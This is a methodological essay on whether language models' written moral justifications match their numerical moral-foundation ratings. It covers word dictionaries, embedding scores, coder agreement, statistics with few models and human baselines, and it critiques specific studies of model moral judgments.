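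Random guessing is easy to beat when a label is rare. If a label applies to a proportion p of the tweets, random guessing is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², while always answering "no" is right with probability 1 − p. Working backward from the published baselines gives the first two columns of this table:

| Foundation | Tweets with the label | Accuracy of always answering "no" | FrameAxis scores | BERT embeddings |
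|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 26% | 73.8% | 74.0% | 76.8% |
| Fairness | 22% | 77.8% | 79.5% | 77.4% |
| Loyalty | 13% | 87.5% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Authority | 13% | 87.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% |
| Sanctity | 6% | 93.5% | 93.3% | 93.5% |

(The paper gives two conflicting baselines for sanctity, apparently because it swapped two values in one place. The table uses the more plausible one.)

For loyalty and sanctity, neither classifier was more accurate than a program that always labels the foundation absent. Accuracy is a coarse measure, so the scores may still rank texts better than chance. But the classifier could also learn from labeled examples how to combine the FrameAxis scores, an advantage that Kirgis's analysis did not have. The test provides little evidence about whether raw intensity measures how much a comment is about a foundation.

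### Trained classifiers and human coders

A classifier learns from texts that people have labeled. It converts a new text into numbers and returns a probability for each moral foundation. Because it can process the whole sentence, it may connect "crashed" and "nobody would have known" with care, and account for words like "not".

*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) introduced a publicly available classifier of moral content, made by further training a language model on labeled texts from several domains. The paper reports that Mformer consistently performed best in its comparisons, including on types of text it had not seen in training, and that some analyses reached different conclusions with Mformer than with word counts.

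The main danger is using a classifier on a different kind of text from the one it was built for. When Mokhberian and colleagues applied their tweet classifier to news headlines, sanctity was more closely related to care than it had been on Twitter, and loyalty was more closely related to fairness and authority. Journalists may combine these concerns differently, or the classifier may have misclassified headlines. The researchers had no labeled headlines to check which explanation was right. Anyone who uses a classifier on models' justifications has the same problem until people have labeled a sample of them.

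People can also label the justifications by hand. At least three trained annotators read each of the tweets and marked all the virtues and vices they found relevant, if any. Mokhberian and colleagues kept a label if two or more annotators had chosen it. Suppose one annotator marks the invented comment as authority, another as care, and a third as both. Each foundation gets two votes, so the comment counts for both. A model's vocabulary profile is then the percentage of its comments with each label, though it now reflects the ideas in the comments as much as their words. Annotators can also use a liberty label, which the dictionaries lack.

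Coding is slow, and coders disagree, especially about rare foundations. Say that two coders each find sanctity in 6 of 100 comments but agree on only one of the six. They still agree on 90 comments, because both left 89 of them unlabeled. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Observed agreement is 90 percent and chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94², or about 0.887, so kappa is 0.013/0.113, or about 0.11, which is little better than chance. Reporting only "90 percent agreement" would hide this.

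What coders see can also affect their labels. Coders who see the vignette may label the scene instead of the comment, but without it they learn little from a remark like "He should have known better." Whether to hide the model's rating is easier to decide, because a coder who sees a 4 may look harder for a serious violation.

A language model can do the coding from a prompt containing the definitions and a comment. This costs far less and makes it possible to code thousands of comments, but the coding model may share the biases of the models it evaluates. If it tends to label every kind of wrongdoing as harm, it will apply the care label to comments about disobedience, and its labels will be consistent but wrong. Researchers therefore still need to have people label a sample and to report agreement separately for each foundation.

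### Negation

Some comments use care words to deny that anyone suffered. A model might give a rating of 0 to the man who drinks his coffee with a stirring spoon and explain, "It's unusual, but no one was harmed." A word count records "harmed" as a care vice. FrameAxis also gives the word a large similarity to the care axis, and its score doesn't account for "no one". If a model writes this about every harmless scene, it will use more care words for the scenes it rates lowest.

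Mokhberian and colleagues point out that "This is not fair" gets a positive fairness bias, as if it were praise. They add that intensity avoids this problem because it counts both ends of the axis. That is right for "not fair", which is a complaint about fairness, but it doesn't help with "no one was harmed", which mentions care but reports no violation. Matching that phrase to care is correct if the researcher wants to know which concerns the model brings up, and wrong if the vocabulary is supposed to show which concerns made the act seem wrong.

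Kwak and colleagues ran into the same limitation with the review "There was no ambience", which their method placed closer to "beautiful" than to "ugly". They then tried a model that embeds whole sentences, which gave the review a similarity of 0.62 to "ambience is ugly" and 0.32 to "ambience is beautiful". This is a single example, but it suggests that methods that process whole sentences handle negation better. For comments about moral violations, a simple precaution is to analyze low-rated vignettes separately.

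### Comments that repeat the scene

The curfew vignette contains the word "father", which is on the authority list. A model that begins its comment with "The girl ignored her father's orders" gets an authority match for summarizing the scene, even if the rest of the comment is about accidents. Because the designers wrote each scene to illustrate one foundation, a model that repeats the scene's words will tend to match the intended foundation. This can make its ratings and reasons appear consistent.

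This also affects another of Simmons's findings, that one GPT-3.5 model used more of a foundation's words in scenarios that clearly involved that foundation. The model may have recognized the relevant concern, or it may have repeated words from the prompt. In the same study, the model's word use differed from the human consensus more than an individual person's usually did.

Kwak and colleagues removed topic words before computing their scores. In restaurant reviews, "food" is so common and so much closer to "savory" than to "unsavory" (0.43 against 0.16) that it would distort the results. Kirgis describes no such step. Removing every word that appears in the vignette would deal with repetition, but it would also delete "father" from "A daughter should do as her father tells her", where the word is part of the reason. Comparing different models' comments on the same vignette is safer, since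 they could all repeat the same words, but a model that often restates the question will still look different from one that gives only its reason.

### Short comments and rare words

Raw counts grow with length, so researchers usually divide by the number of words, but wordy comments then score lower. Suppose the invented comment also included "as most people in her situation would probably have realized afterwards." If these eleven words all have zero similarity to the axis and the baseline is zero, the care intensity drops by half, from 0.027 to 0.014, although the moral content is the same. A model that writes long-winded comments would thus score lower on every foundation. Simmons's shares avoid this because neutral words don't enter the formula, but when a comment has only one or two matches, a single word can change a share from 0 to 100 percent.

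Word counts from short comments are also noisy. If 5 percent of a model's words are on the care list and occur independently of one another, a 15-word comment has a 46 percent chance of containing none of them, compared with less than 1 percent for a 100-word comment. Averaging over many comments helps with common foundations, but less with rare ones. If only 0.5 percent of the words are sanctity words, a hundred 15-word comments contain seven or eight of them on average, with a standard deviation of almost three. A difference of a third between two models' use of sanctity words could then easily be due to chance.

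Kwak and colleagues tested whether a text's score could be due to chance by drawing 1,000 random samples from the full collection, each as large as the text. If few of these samples have a score as extreme as the text's, chance is an unlikely explanation. The same test would work for a model's justifications, provided the samples also resemble them in comment length and choice of vignettes.

A low word count can also reflect the choice of words on the list more than the model's reasoning. The sanctity list runs from "holy" and "chaste" to "filth" and "disease". A response that condemns the teenager in the wave pool for "unhygienic" behaviour expresses a concern about purity, but a word count misses it unless "unhygienic" is on the list. FrameAxis can detect it if "unhygienic" lies near "filth" in the embedding space. A low sanctity word count is therefore weak evidence that a model rarely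 reasons in terms of purity, particularly if its sanctity ratings are high.

### Translated dictionaries

Comparisons across languages need a dictionary for each language, and these differ in size. *Development and validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary* presents a version with 718 terms, more than twice the 324 entries in the English original. A simplified Chinese version has 590 words or phrases, according to *How social media expression can reveal personality*. One English stem may need several entries in another language, so a dictionary with more entries doesn't necessarily cover more of the moral vocabulary that people use.

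Translating a moral word list into Japanese can expand it, so a Japanese text can have more matches than its English translation without placing more weight on morality. Comparing each category's share of the matches doesn't fully solve this, because translation may expand the authority list more than the care list. Even with a perfect one-to-one translation, differences between English and Japanese users could come from the connotations of particular words and not from the cultures, a problem raised in the Japanese study of fairness and Twitter language.

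A model's questionnaire ratings change with the language of the prompt. To find out whether its reasons change too, researchers could translate all the justifications into one language and score them there, but the translator, human or machine, would then be choosing the moral words. Bilingual coders who read the original justifications would avoid this problem, but this would take much more work.

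## What it means for ratings and vocabulary to agree

When each of several models has a rating profile and a vocabulary profile, the two kinds of profile can agree in different senses. The same data can show perfect agreement in one sense and none in another.

### Three levels of agreement

The smallest unit of comparison is a single item. A model's rating of the curfew scene counts toward its authority score, so the rating and the comment agree if the comment describes the girl's disobedience as wrong.

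Ratings and vocabulary agree within a model when all the moral foundations fall in the same order in both. If the model rates care violations most severely and loyalty violations least severely, its comments should use care language most and loyalty language least.

Agreement between ratings and vocabulary across models is assessed separately for each moral foundation. For example, models that rate care violations more severely than other models do should also use more care language.

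Here are invented figures for three models:

| | Care rating (0–4) | Loyalty rating (0–4) | Care share of moral words | Loyalty share of moral words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Model C | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

Model A has the highest care rating and the highest share of care words, and Model C has the lowest of both. For loyalty, Model C is highest on both measures and Model A is lowest. The two measures therefore rank the models in the same order, with a correlation of 1 for each foundation. But within each model, they rank the foundations in opposite orders, because every model rates care violations more severely than loyalty violations but uses more loyalty words than care words.

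The dictionary alone could cause this. The loyalty list contains common words such as "family" and "group", which could raise all three loyalty shares by a similar amount, putting loyalty ahead of care in every model's vocabulary without changing which model uses the most loyalty words. Unusually severe care scenes would likewise raise every model's care rating. Anything that affects all the models alike can distort comparisons within a model but has little effect on comparisons between models.

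The drawback of this immunity is that agreement between models shows only how a model differs from the others in the sample. Model A has the most care-heavy vocabulary of the three, but its comments still contain more loyalty words than care words.

Subtracting a baseline can make the foundations easier to compare. If the baseline is the average of the three models, Model A's ratings become +0.2 on care and −0.2 on loyalty, and its vocabulary scores become +0.02 on care and −0.02 on loyalty. Its two profiles now agree. But adding a fourth model would change the baseline and could reverse the result.

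A human baseline would be more stable. Kirgis used one for ratings, but a vocabulary baseline would require people to explain their ratings of the same vignettes in their own words. The people who tested the vignettes only picked a reason from a list.

Ratings and vocabulary can also agree within models but not between them. All the models might rate care violations most severely and use care words most often, perhaps because they learned from similar texts, while the small differences between their ratings are unrelated to the differences in their vocabulary. A researcher who made only one of these comparisons would report either strong agreement or none, depending on which one they made.

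### One answer, two foundations

A rating is classified by the moral foundation assigned to its item, while a justification is classified by the words it uses. If a model rates the curfew scene 4 and explains that the girl could have crashed, the rating counts toward authority and the comment toward care. The two are counted as disagreeing, even though a severe rating fits well with worry about a crash.

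If this happens often, it can distort a whole profile. For example, a model might rate ten disobedience scenes at an average of 2.9. In six of them, which average 3.5, its comments are about danger. In the other four, which average 2.0, it objects to the disobedience itself. The authority score of 2.9 therefore mostly reflects danger. The mismatch is between the model's reasons and the designers' labels, but a researcher who compares the score with the model's few authority words will conclude that its ratings and reasons diverge.

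A table with the intended foundations as rows and the comments' foundations as columns would show where the two differ. For this model, the authority row would have six comments under care and four under authority. Researchers could compare this row with the reasons people picked for the same scenes, since people mostly picked authority.

Fixing the problem by counting each rating under the foundation its comment mentions would build some agreement into the result, because the comment would then help determine both profiles. It would also be unclear where to count a rating whose comment mentions harm, obedience and trust.

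### Why six models are too few

Researchers can measure agreement between models with a rank correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them. That suits this comparison, because nobody knows how many care words should correspond to 0.2 points on a rating scale. For n models without ties, the formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

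Here d is the difference between a model's rank in the ratings and its rank in the vocabulary. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 on average if they are unrelated.

Oliver and colleagues tested six models, one from each of six companies. Suppose six such models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 in their care ratings and 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 in their care vocabulary. The squared differences add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. Most psychologists would consider that high, but with only six models it isn't statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Of the 720 possible orders, 42, or 5.8 percent, give a correlation at least that far from zero in either direction. A positive correlation must be at least 0.89 to be significant, which means the two rankings can differ by at most two swaps, each between a separate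 pair of neighbouring models.

A moderate correlation is close to useless with so few models. A Pearson correlation of 0.6 across six models has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.95. A study would need about 20 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6.

Testing more versions from the same six companies helps less than it seems to, because a company's models often share training data and methods. Adding scenes makes each model's profile more precise but doesn't increase the number of models. A researcher who tests five foundations separately has about a 16 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" correlation even if none exists, assuming the tests are independent.

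Comparisons within a model use even less data. Five foundations can be ranked in only 120 ways, and a positive correlation is significant at the 5 percent level only if all five have exactly the same order in the ratings and the vocabulary.

Comparing ratings and vocabulary item by item provides the most data. With a hundred scenes, a researcher can check whether a single model uses more authority language in its comments on the disobedience scenes it rates more severely. This doesn't show how the model compares with others, but it doesn't require models from more companies.

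### Noisy measures

Measurement error usually makes agreement look weaker than it is. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between the models and not noise. If the errors in the two measures are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of vocabulary)

If the true correlation is 0.9, and the reliability is 0.8 for the ratings and 0.4 for the vocabulary scores, the expected observed correlation is 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.4), or about 0.51. A reliability of 0.4 is plausible for the vocabulary of a foundation that models rarely mention. Even a perfect true correlation would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.57. With six models, neither figure would be distinguishable from chance, so failing to find agreement between ratings and vocabulary would be only weak evidence that they disagree.

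Researchers can estimate the reliability of a vocabulary profile by splitting the scenes into two random halves and scoring each half separately. If the scores from the two halves correlate at r across models, the reliability of the full set is approximately 2r / (1 + r). For example, a correlation of 0.25 gives a reliability of 0.4.

Researchers can run the formula backward to estimate the true correlation from the observed one, but this is risky if the reliabilities are uncertain. If the researcher in the example had mistakenly estimated the vocabulary's reliability at 0.2, the "corrected" correlation would be 0.51/0.4, or about 1.27, which is impossible.

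Errors can also make agreement look stronger. When a model writes its comment right after its rating, a 4 that it gave by chance may lead to a harsher comment than a 3 would have. The two measures then share the same error. Researchers can avoid this by collecting ratings and comments in separate sets of calls, though they can then no longer match each comment to a specific rating.

### Correlations with the wrong foundation

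A solid correlation between care ratings and care words might only mean that models with high care ratings use more moral words of every kind. To check whether the two measures share anything specific to care, researchers can use a multitrait-multimethod table, which shows how each foundation's score on one measure correlates with the scores for all the foundations on the other. The correlations for matching foundations should be clearly positive and higher than the rest.

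*Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use* contains the figures for such a table, although they describe people. The researchers gave 304 Japanese Twitter users the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and counted words from the Japanese dictionary in their tweets. Matching foundations are in bold:

| Words in tweets | Care score | Fairness score | Loyalty score | Authority score | Sanctity score |
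|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | **0.16** | 0.20 | −0.03 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Fairness | 0.13 | **0.22** | −0.03 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Loyalty | 0.18 | 0.25 | **0.03** | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Authority | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.02 | **−0.02** | 0.12 |
| Sanctity | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.01 | −0.08 | **0.00** |

With 304 people, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.11 to be distinguishable from chance. The bold figures for care and fairness are larger than this, but by themselves they don't show that people's vocabulary matches their concerns for these two foundations. People with high fairness scores used more words from all five lists, and their scores correlated slightly more strongly with loyalty and authority words than with fairness words. The care scores have the same problem.

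People who used many loyalty words also tended to use many authority words (a correlation of 0.81), and the correlations between the other pairs of word lists ranged from 0.28 to 0.77. These correlations are far higher than any between a list and a questionnaire score, which suggests that the word counts mostly measured a general habit of writing about certain topics.

When the researchers used all five questionnaire scores together to predict word counts, higher fairness scores predicted more words from every list, and higher authority scores predicted fewer. Together, the five scores explained only 8 to 11 percent of the variation in the counts for each list. On their own, authority scores had almost no relationship with the word counts, but people with high authority scores also tended to have high fairness scores. The negative result for authority therefore means that among people equally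 concerned about fairness, those who valued authority more used fewer dictionary words.

The researchers argue that fairness and authority trade off against each other and that fairness is central to moral language online. A simpler explanation is that people who care about rights tweet more about politics, where words from all the lists are common. Only one fairness item, about whether someone was denied their rights, predicted the word counts. The researchers present the study as exploratory, and it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

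The same table for language models would contain 25 correlations between ratings and vocabulary. With six models, some of these would be high by chance, and the comparison between matching and non-matching foundations would be very unstable.

### Controls

A model's ratings and comments can seem to agree because both are about the same scenes. To test for this, a researcher can pair each model's ratings with another model's comments on the same scenes. If Model A's ratings match Model B's comments as well as they match Model A's own, the agreement is not specific to Model A. To test agreement on individual scenes, a researcher can shuffle one model's comments among its disobedience scenes. If severe ratings appear with authority language just as often after the shuffle, the comments were not tied to particular ratings.

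A model's comments can repeat words from the vignette, so another control is to score the vignettes with the same dictionary. If the vignettes' scores match the model's ratings as well as the comments' scores do, the comments provide no additional evidence of agreement.

It is also important to compare texts of equal length, for instance by drawing the same number of words from each model's comments. Evidence for this comes from *Development and validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary*. In that study, 386 people read short explanations of the five foundations and listed as many situations as they could in which someone followed or violated each one. The researchers correlated people's questionnaire scores with three features of what they wrote about the same foundation:

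| Foundation | Number of situations | Total words | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Fairness | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Loyalty | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Authority | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Sanctity | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

For every foundation, people's scores were more closely related to the length of their text than to the number of dictionary words in it. People who cared more about sanctity wrote more about it but used barely more of the words on the sanctity list. The instructions told people which foundation to write about, which is fairly close to what researchers ask of a model. If a raw count of dictionary words grows with text length, it could agree with ratings for reasons that have little to do with moral vocabulary.

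Length can also be informative, since someone with a strong concern may have more to say. Cutting all the texts to the same length removes that information, so it makes sense to report the results both with and without the cut.

### How well people's words match their moral concerns

People provide a baseline for judging how well a model's ratings and vocabulary agree. Psychologists long treated moral words as a sign of moral concerns without testing the connection in individuals. Graham, Haidt and Nosek introduced the original Moral Foundations Dictionary in 2009 and used it to compare the sermons of liberal and conservative preachers. According to *Development and validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary*, the liberal preachers used more care, fairness and loyalty words and fewer authority and sanctity words. On questionnaires, however, conservatives score higher on loyalty.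 A later replication only partly confirmed the sermon findings.

Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, directly tested whether people's language predicts their scores on the questionnaire. They recruited 2,691 English speakers through a research website, where participants completed the questionnaire and gave access to their Facebook posts. They collected 107,798 posts, an average of 40 posts and 1,158 words per person. They then trained statistical models on the posts and scores, and tested the predictions on people left out of the training.

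The table shows how much of the variation in people's scores each kind of language measure predicted. The last column, calculated from the published coefficients, shows the change in matching virtue words associated with a one standard deviation rise in a person's score, with the other four scores held constant.

| Foundation | Original dictionary | Second dictionary | All language (BERT) | Matching virtue words |
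|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1.0% | 2.7% | 8.8% | +18% |
| Fairness | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3.2% | +11% |
| Loyalty | 1.3% | 2.8% | 11.7% | no clear change |
| Authority | 1.6% | 4.8% | 18.8% | no clear change |
| Sanctity | 2.2% | 10.0% | 20.9% | +42% |

The dictionaries performed poorly for every foundation except sanctity. The best result, 10 percent, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32, and 0.3 percent corresponds to about 0.05. Kennedy and colleagues also combined the dictionaries with word embeddings, which helped for most foundations but never predicted more than about 10 percent. BERT, which processed all of the text, did better for every foundation, so the posts clearly contained more information than the moral words alone.

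Sanctity was the easiest concern to detect, largely because of religion. People who scored high on it posted more prayers, Bible quotations and thanks to God. They also used about 18 percent fewer sexual words and 16 percent fewer swear words. A concern can therefore affect which words someone avoids, and a count of moral vocabulary can't detect that.

People with high care scores wrote more about charity and health. Part of the link between care scores and care words reflected participants' age and sex. Women used more care words than men, and adjusting for age and sex reduced the increase in care words associated with high scores from 18 to 11 percent. Similar problems can arise with language models if, for example, newer models both give higher care ratings and write in a different style.

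Fairness was the hardest concern to detect, although people who scored high on it wrote more about politics, including health care, human rights and gun control. The questionnaire scores for fairness were also the least reliable, at 0.64 compared with 0.87 for sanctity, but that isn't enough to explain the gap. The BERT results correspond to correlations of about 0.18 for fairness and 0.46 for sanctity, and correcting for reliability raises them only to 0.22 and 0.49. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that people also differed less in how much they cared about fairness, which makes any correlation harder to find.

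The results for loyalty and authority are the most problematic for dictionary methods. People who scored higher on these foundations did not use more of the matching dictionary words. People with high loyalty scores wrote more about team sports and members of the military, and those with high authority scores wrote more about family, social events and daily life.

The second dictionary still predicted 4.8 percent of the variation in authority scores, but the prediction used all ten word lists together, so words for other foundations could have contributed. The percentages in the table are therefore not evidence that authority words reveal a concern with authority.

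When measured with the dictionary, people's authority ratings only weakly matched their use of authority words. A similarly weak match in a language model would therefore not be unique to language models, while a close match would be stronger than the one found in people.

The comparison is also difficult because the strongest human results involve virtue words, which explanations of why an act is wrong probably use less. A model giving such an explanation will often use vice words, such as "betrayed" or "disobeyed". Among the Facebook users, fairness was the only foundation for which stronger concern went with more of the matching vice words, about 12 percent more for each standard deviation. People with high loyalty scores used fewer words for betrayal, and people with high sanctity scores used fewer words for degradation. *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language* (Kennedy,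 Atari and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of almost the same sample, also linked care and sanctity to virtue words, and authority to lower use of vice words.

### Moral language is rare in everyday talk

The results are weak partly because people seldom write about morality. Only a few percent of everyday conversations and Facebook posts have moral content. If the figure is 2 or 3 percent, a person with 40 posts has roughly one moral post, which is very little material for a profile of five foundations.

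Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, faced the same scarcity even though they picked 12 Reddit forums where they expected moral discussion. Random sampling would have found too few moral comments, so they scored every comment by its similarity to moral words and drew half the sample from the top 5 percent. In the final set of 16,123 comments, labels for loyalty, sanctity and proportionality were still uncommon.

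Scarcity can't be the whole explanation. The Japanese Twitter users averaged 4,092 tweets and about 146,000 words each, over a hundred times as much text as the Facebook users, but their loyalty, authority and sanctity scores were still unrelated to the matching words. The translated dictionary and the topics people tweet about may partly explain this.

When a language model comments on a hundred moral violations, nearly everything it writes is about morality, and each comment is about the act it has just rated. Its ratings should therefore match its vocabulary much better than a person's questionnaire answers match their posts about football or family dinners. A model that only equalled the human correlations would be doing rather badly. A fairer comparison would have people rate the same vignettes and explain each rating in a sentence.

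## Tests that take a judgment and its reason from the same answer

Very few researchers have compared a model's moral judgment with the reason it gives in the same answer. Kirgis's test is the most direct, because he asked models for numerical ratings, let them explain each one, and measured the moral vocabulary of the explanations. Other researchers have asked for yes-or-no verdicts or had models pick their reasons from a list.

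### Ratings and comments from six companies' models

Kirgis tested 21 models: six from OpenAI, four each from Anthropic and Google, three from Meta, and two each from DeepSeek and xAI. Newer models have since replaced all of them, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Each model rated 116 vignettes. In his slides on an earlier version of the study, Kirgis counts 15 of these as harmless breaches of social norms, such as reading the end of a spy novel first, which leaves 101 for the six moral foundations.

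Compared with people, the models were most lenient about disloyalty, and OpenAI's models were especially lenient. In one of the loyalty scenes, a mayor says that the neighboring town is much better. The models judged violations of liberty, care and fairness more harshly than people did. Most companies' models rated the harmless scenes close to zero, but xAI's and Meta's rated them at least as severely as people did.

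Kirgis also checked which ratings rise and fall together across models. Models that rated disloyalty harshly tended to rate disobedience and impurity harshly too, as moral foundations theory predicts. But care ratings were strongly correlated with authority and sanctity ratings and not with fairness ratings, although the theory pairs care with fairness. Kirgis suspects that this is because every company tries to prevent toxic output. These correlations complicate any comparison between ratings and vocabulary, because a model with high care ratings may also have high sanctity ratings, and its care words could match either.

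He then used principal component analysis, which condenses many ratings into the few axes along which the models differ most. The first axis mostly reflected loyalty ratings. The second separated models that rated sanctity violations harshly from those that rated fairness and liberty violations harshly. On the resulting map, models from the same company mostly lay close together. The models from xAI, Meta and DeepSeek were closer to the human average than the newer and more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

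For the comments, Kirgis calculated the FrameAxis intensity of each foundation and charted it by company. Intensity measures how far a text's words lean toward either end of a moral axis. xAI's models used less care and fairness language than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kirgis writes that this matches the trend in the ratings, and that the chart of moral language and the map of the ratings show "striking similarities" across multiple dimensions.

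### How much the similarity proves

Kirgis judged this similarity by eye. He reports no correlation between the ratings and the language scores and no test of whether chance could explain the resemblance. The two figures are also hard to compare, since one shows models as points on two axes and the other shows an average for each company and foundation.

The map and the finding about xAI's comments may also concern different values. xAI's models are close to the human average on the map, but its first axis is mostly about loyalty, so their position may largely reflect how they rate disloyalty. The finding about their comments concerns care and fairness. Fairness helps define the second axis, but Kirgis doesn't name care in his description of either one. A closer test would compare care ratings with care language and loyalty ratings with loyalty language. The largest difference in the ratings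 was OpenAI's leniency about disloyalty, but Kirgis doesn't discuss whether OpenAI's models also use less loyalty language than the others.

The one pattern he describes could easily be a coincidence. If the order of the four companies he names were random, xAI would come last in care language one time in four. It also came last in fairness language, but the two scores probably rise and fall together, so the second result adds less evidence than an independent one would. xAI's average also depends on only two models, Grok 2 and Grok 3.

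His data would allow a proper test, a rank correlation between the 21 models' care ratings and their care language. A correlation above about 0.44 would be statistically significant, although models from the same company are too similar to count as fully independent. The slides also list a grouping based only on the models' justifications, which the paper omits. Comparing it with a grouping based on the ratings would have been another way to check the resemblance.

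Because Kirgis averaged the language scores by company, the result supports, at most, agreement between companies. It doesn't show agreement within any single model, or that a particular comment fits its rating.

xAI's lower scores could also be due to the harmless scenes. A model that rates the rotary phone owner 0 may well comment that no one was harmed, which FrameAxis would score as care language. xAI's models rated these scenes more severely than most others did, so they may have written such comments less often. Suppose two models have the same care intensity, 0.020, in their comments on the 101 moral scenes. On the 15 harmless scenes, the first often writes that no one was harmed and scores 0.040, while the second scores 0.010. Averaged over all 116 scenes, the second model's care intensity is about 17 percent lower, although the two discuss actual wrongdoing in the same way. Kirgis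 doesn't say whether he left the harmless scenes out of the language scores. If the harmless scenes explain the result, Meta's models should also have low care scores, since they rated these scenes severely too.

A similar mix-up can happen with the moral scenes. A model's fairness rating comes only from the fairness vignettes, but its fairness language can come from any comment. Kirgis suggests that models rate disloyalty leniently because the loyalty scenes often pit loyalty against honesty, which companies reward in training. If so, a model might rate the mayor's disloyalty mildly and comment, "He is only giving his honest opinion." The word "honest" probably lies near the fairness axis, so the comment would raise the model's score for fairness language even though it explains a loyalty rating. One good way to test Kirgis's idea would be to count how many comments on loyalty scenes mention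 honesty, since scores for the moral foundations alone can't test it.

Comment length could also affect the scores. Neutral words dilute intensity, so xAI's models would tend to score lower if they wrote longer comments. But that should lower their scores for every foundation, and Kirgis mentions only care and fairness. Comparing average comment lengths would settle the question.

Some comments may also be missing. Kirgis told models to respond "only with the code" (the number) and then allowed them to add a comment, so a model that took the first instruction literally would have left the comment out. The slides report 2,436 ratings and as many one-sentence justifications, which is exactly 21 times 116, so either no model skipped a comment or Kirgis counted the requests he sent. He gives no number for the published version, in which most models answered each vignette ten times. If some models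 commented only on difficult cases, their vocabulary would come from a different set of vignettes than the other models' vocabulary.

Even the size of the dataset is uncertain. The main text lists 21 models and 116 vignettes, but the appendix describes a table with 16 sets of answers to 100 questions, and a formula below it has 129 rows. The 100 questions could be the moral vignettes without the harmless ones. The 16 sets of answers are harder to explain, but the slides also have 16 rows in their formula and 21 models in their summary, so the number may be left over from an even earlier version. If 16 is correct, the map of ratings covers fewer models than the chart of language.

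Finally, the models wrote their comments after their ratings. Some agreement between the two would be unsurprising, so a clear mismatch would have been more informative than the loose resemblance Kirgis found.

He calls his results "provocative, but preliminary", mainly because he had few responses and questions, and that is a fair description of the ratings. The evidence for a match with the models' vocabulary is even weaker. It consists of one observation about two xAI models, now outdated, and a visual comparison that nobody seems to have repeated with numbers.

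### Whether the comments fit the scenes

Oliver and colleagues required a one-sentence justification with every rating, which avoids the problem of missing comments. They checked each of the 2,700 justifications individually to see whether it was about the foundation that the vignette was designed to illustrate, whereas Kirgis compared vocabulary across models.

The share of matching justifications ranged from 61.8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 76.4 percent for DeepSeek V-3 and Grok 3. The differences between foundations were larger. On average, 82 percent of the justifications for care and fairness vignettes matched, compared with 72 percent for liberty, 46 percent for loyalty and only 32 percent for sanctity. (Liberty appears under the binding foundations in this part of the results, apparently in place of authority, for which there is no figure.)

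If these numbers are right, a model's sanctity score is a poor measure of its concern with purity. The four models with published sanctity averages rated these vignettes between 2.36 and 2.92, which is fairly severe, but most of the models' sentences didn't read as being about sanctity. The models may have condemned the acts for other reasons, such as harm or disrespect. In that case, their reasons would differ from those of most people, who chose the intended foundation for these vignettes.

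But the numbers could also be low because the word lists may leave out words like "unhygienic". Comparing the models doesn't show which explanation is right. Among the four models with published averages, DeepSeek V-3 had both the highest sanctity rating and the largest share of matching sentences, 40 percent. Mistral had the second-highest rating but the smallest share of all six models, 22 percent.

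The classification method is also partly circular. A keyword list first assigned a foundation to each sentence. If it matched the vignette's foundation, as it did for 1,903 sentences, the label became final. The other 797 sentences went to a statistical classifier trained only on the first group. Seventy percent of the labels therefore matched the vignettes by construction. The researchers report 88.1 percent accuracy, but they treat the vignette's foundation as the correct answer for every sentence. If a model objects to the girl's drive after curfew because she could have crashed, the right label for the sentence is care, but this accuracy calculation would count that label as an error.

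The figures are also inconsistent. Every model wrote the same number of sentences, so the six shares should average 88.1 percent, but they average 69.5 percent. The overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies for the individual foundations, so small errors in each category can't accumulate in the total, as Oliver and colleagues say they do. The lower figures are close to the share of sentences that matched in the keyword step, so they may describe that step alone. The contrast between care and sanctity is large enough to take seriously, but confirming it would require reading and labeling a sample of the sentences.

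### Yes-or-no verdicts

A verdict contains less information than a rating, but researchers can still check whether a model's words change when its verdict does. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests models on scenes in which someone witnesses a crime. The crime is an assault, a burglary or a fraud, at one of four levels of severity, and the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. For each of 432 scenes, the researchers asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would. They sent these 1,296 prompts to six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

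Each model answered "Yes" or "No" and then gave its reason. The researchers looked up the words of the reason in the second version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary and calculated each foundation's share. The average reason contained almost six moral words, including 2.2 for care, 1.3 for fairness, 1.3 for authority, and 0.9 for loyalty. Sanctity words were so rare that the researchers excluded them.

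The models' reasons had a larger share of fairness and authority words when the verdict was that a crime should be or would be reported, and a larger share of loyalty words when the verdict was the opposite. The researchers calculated these differences for each model and then averaged them, so one unusual model could not dominate the result.

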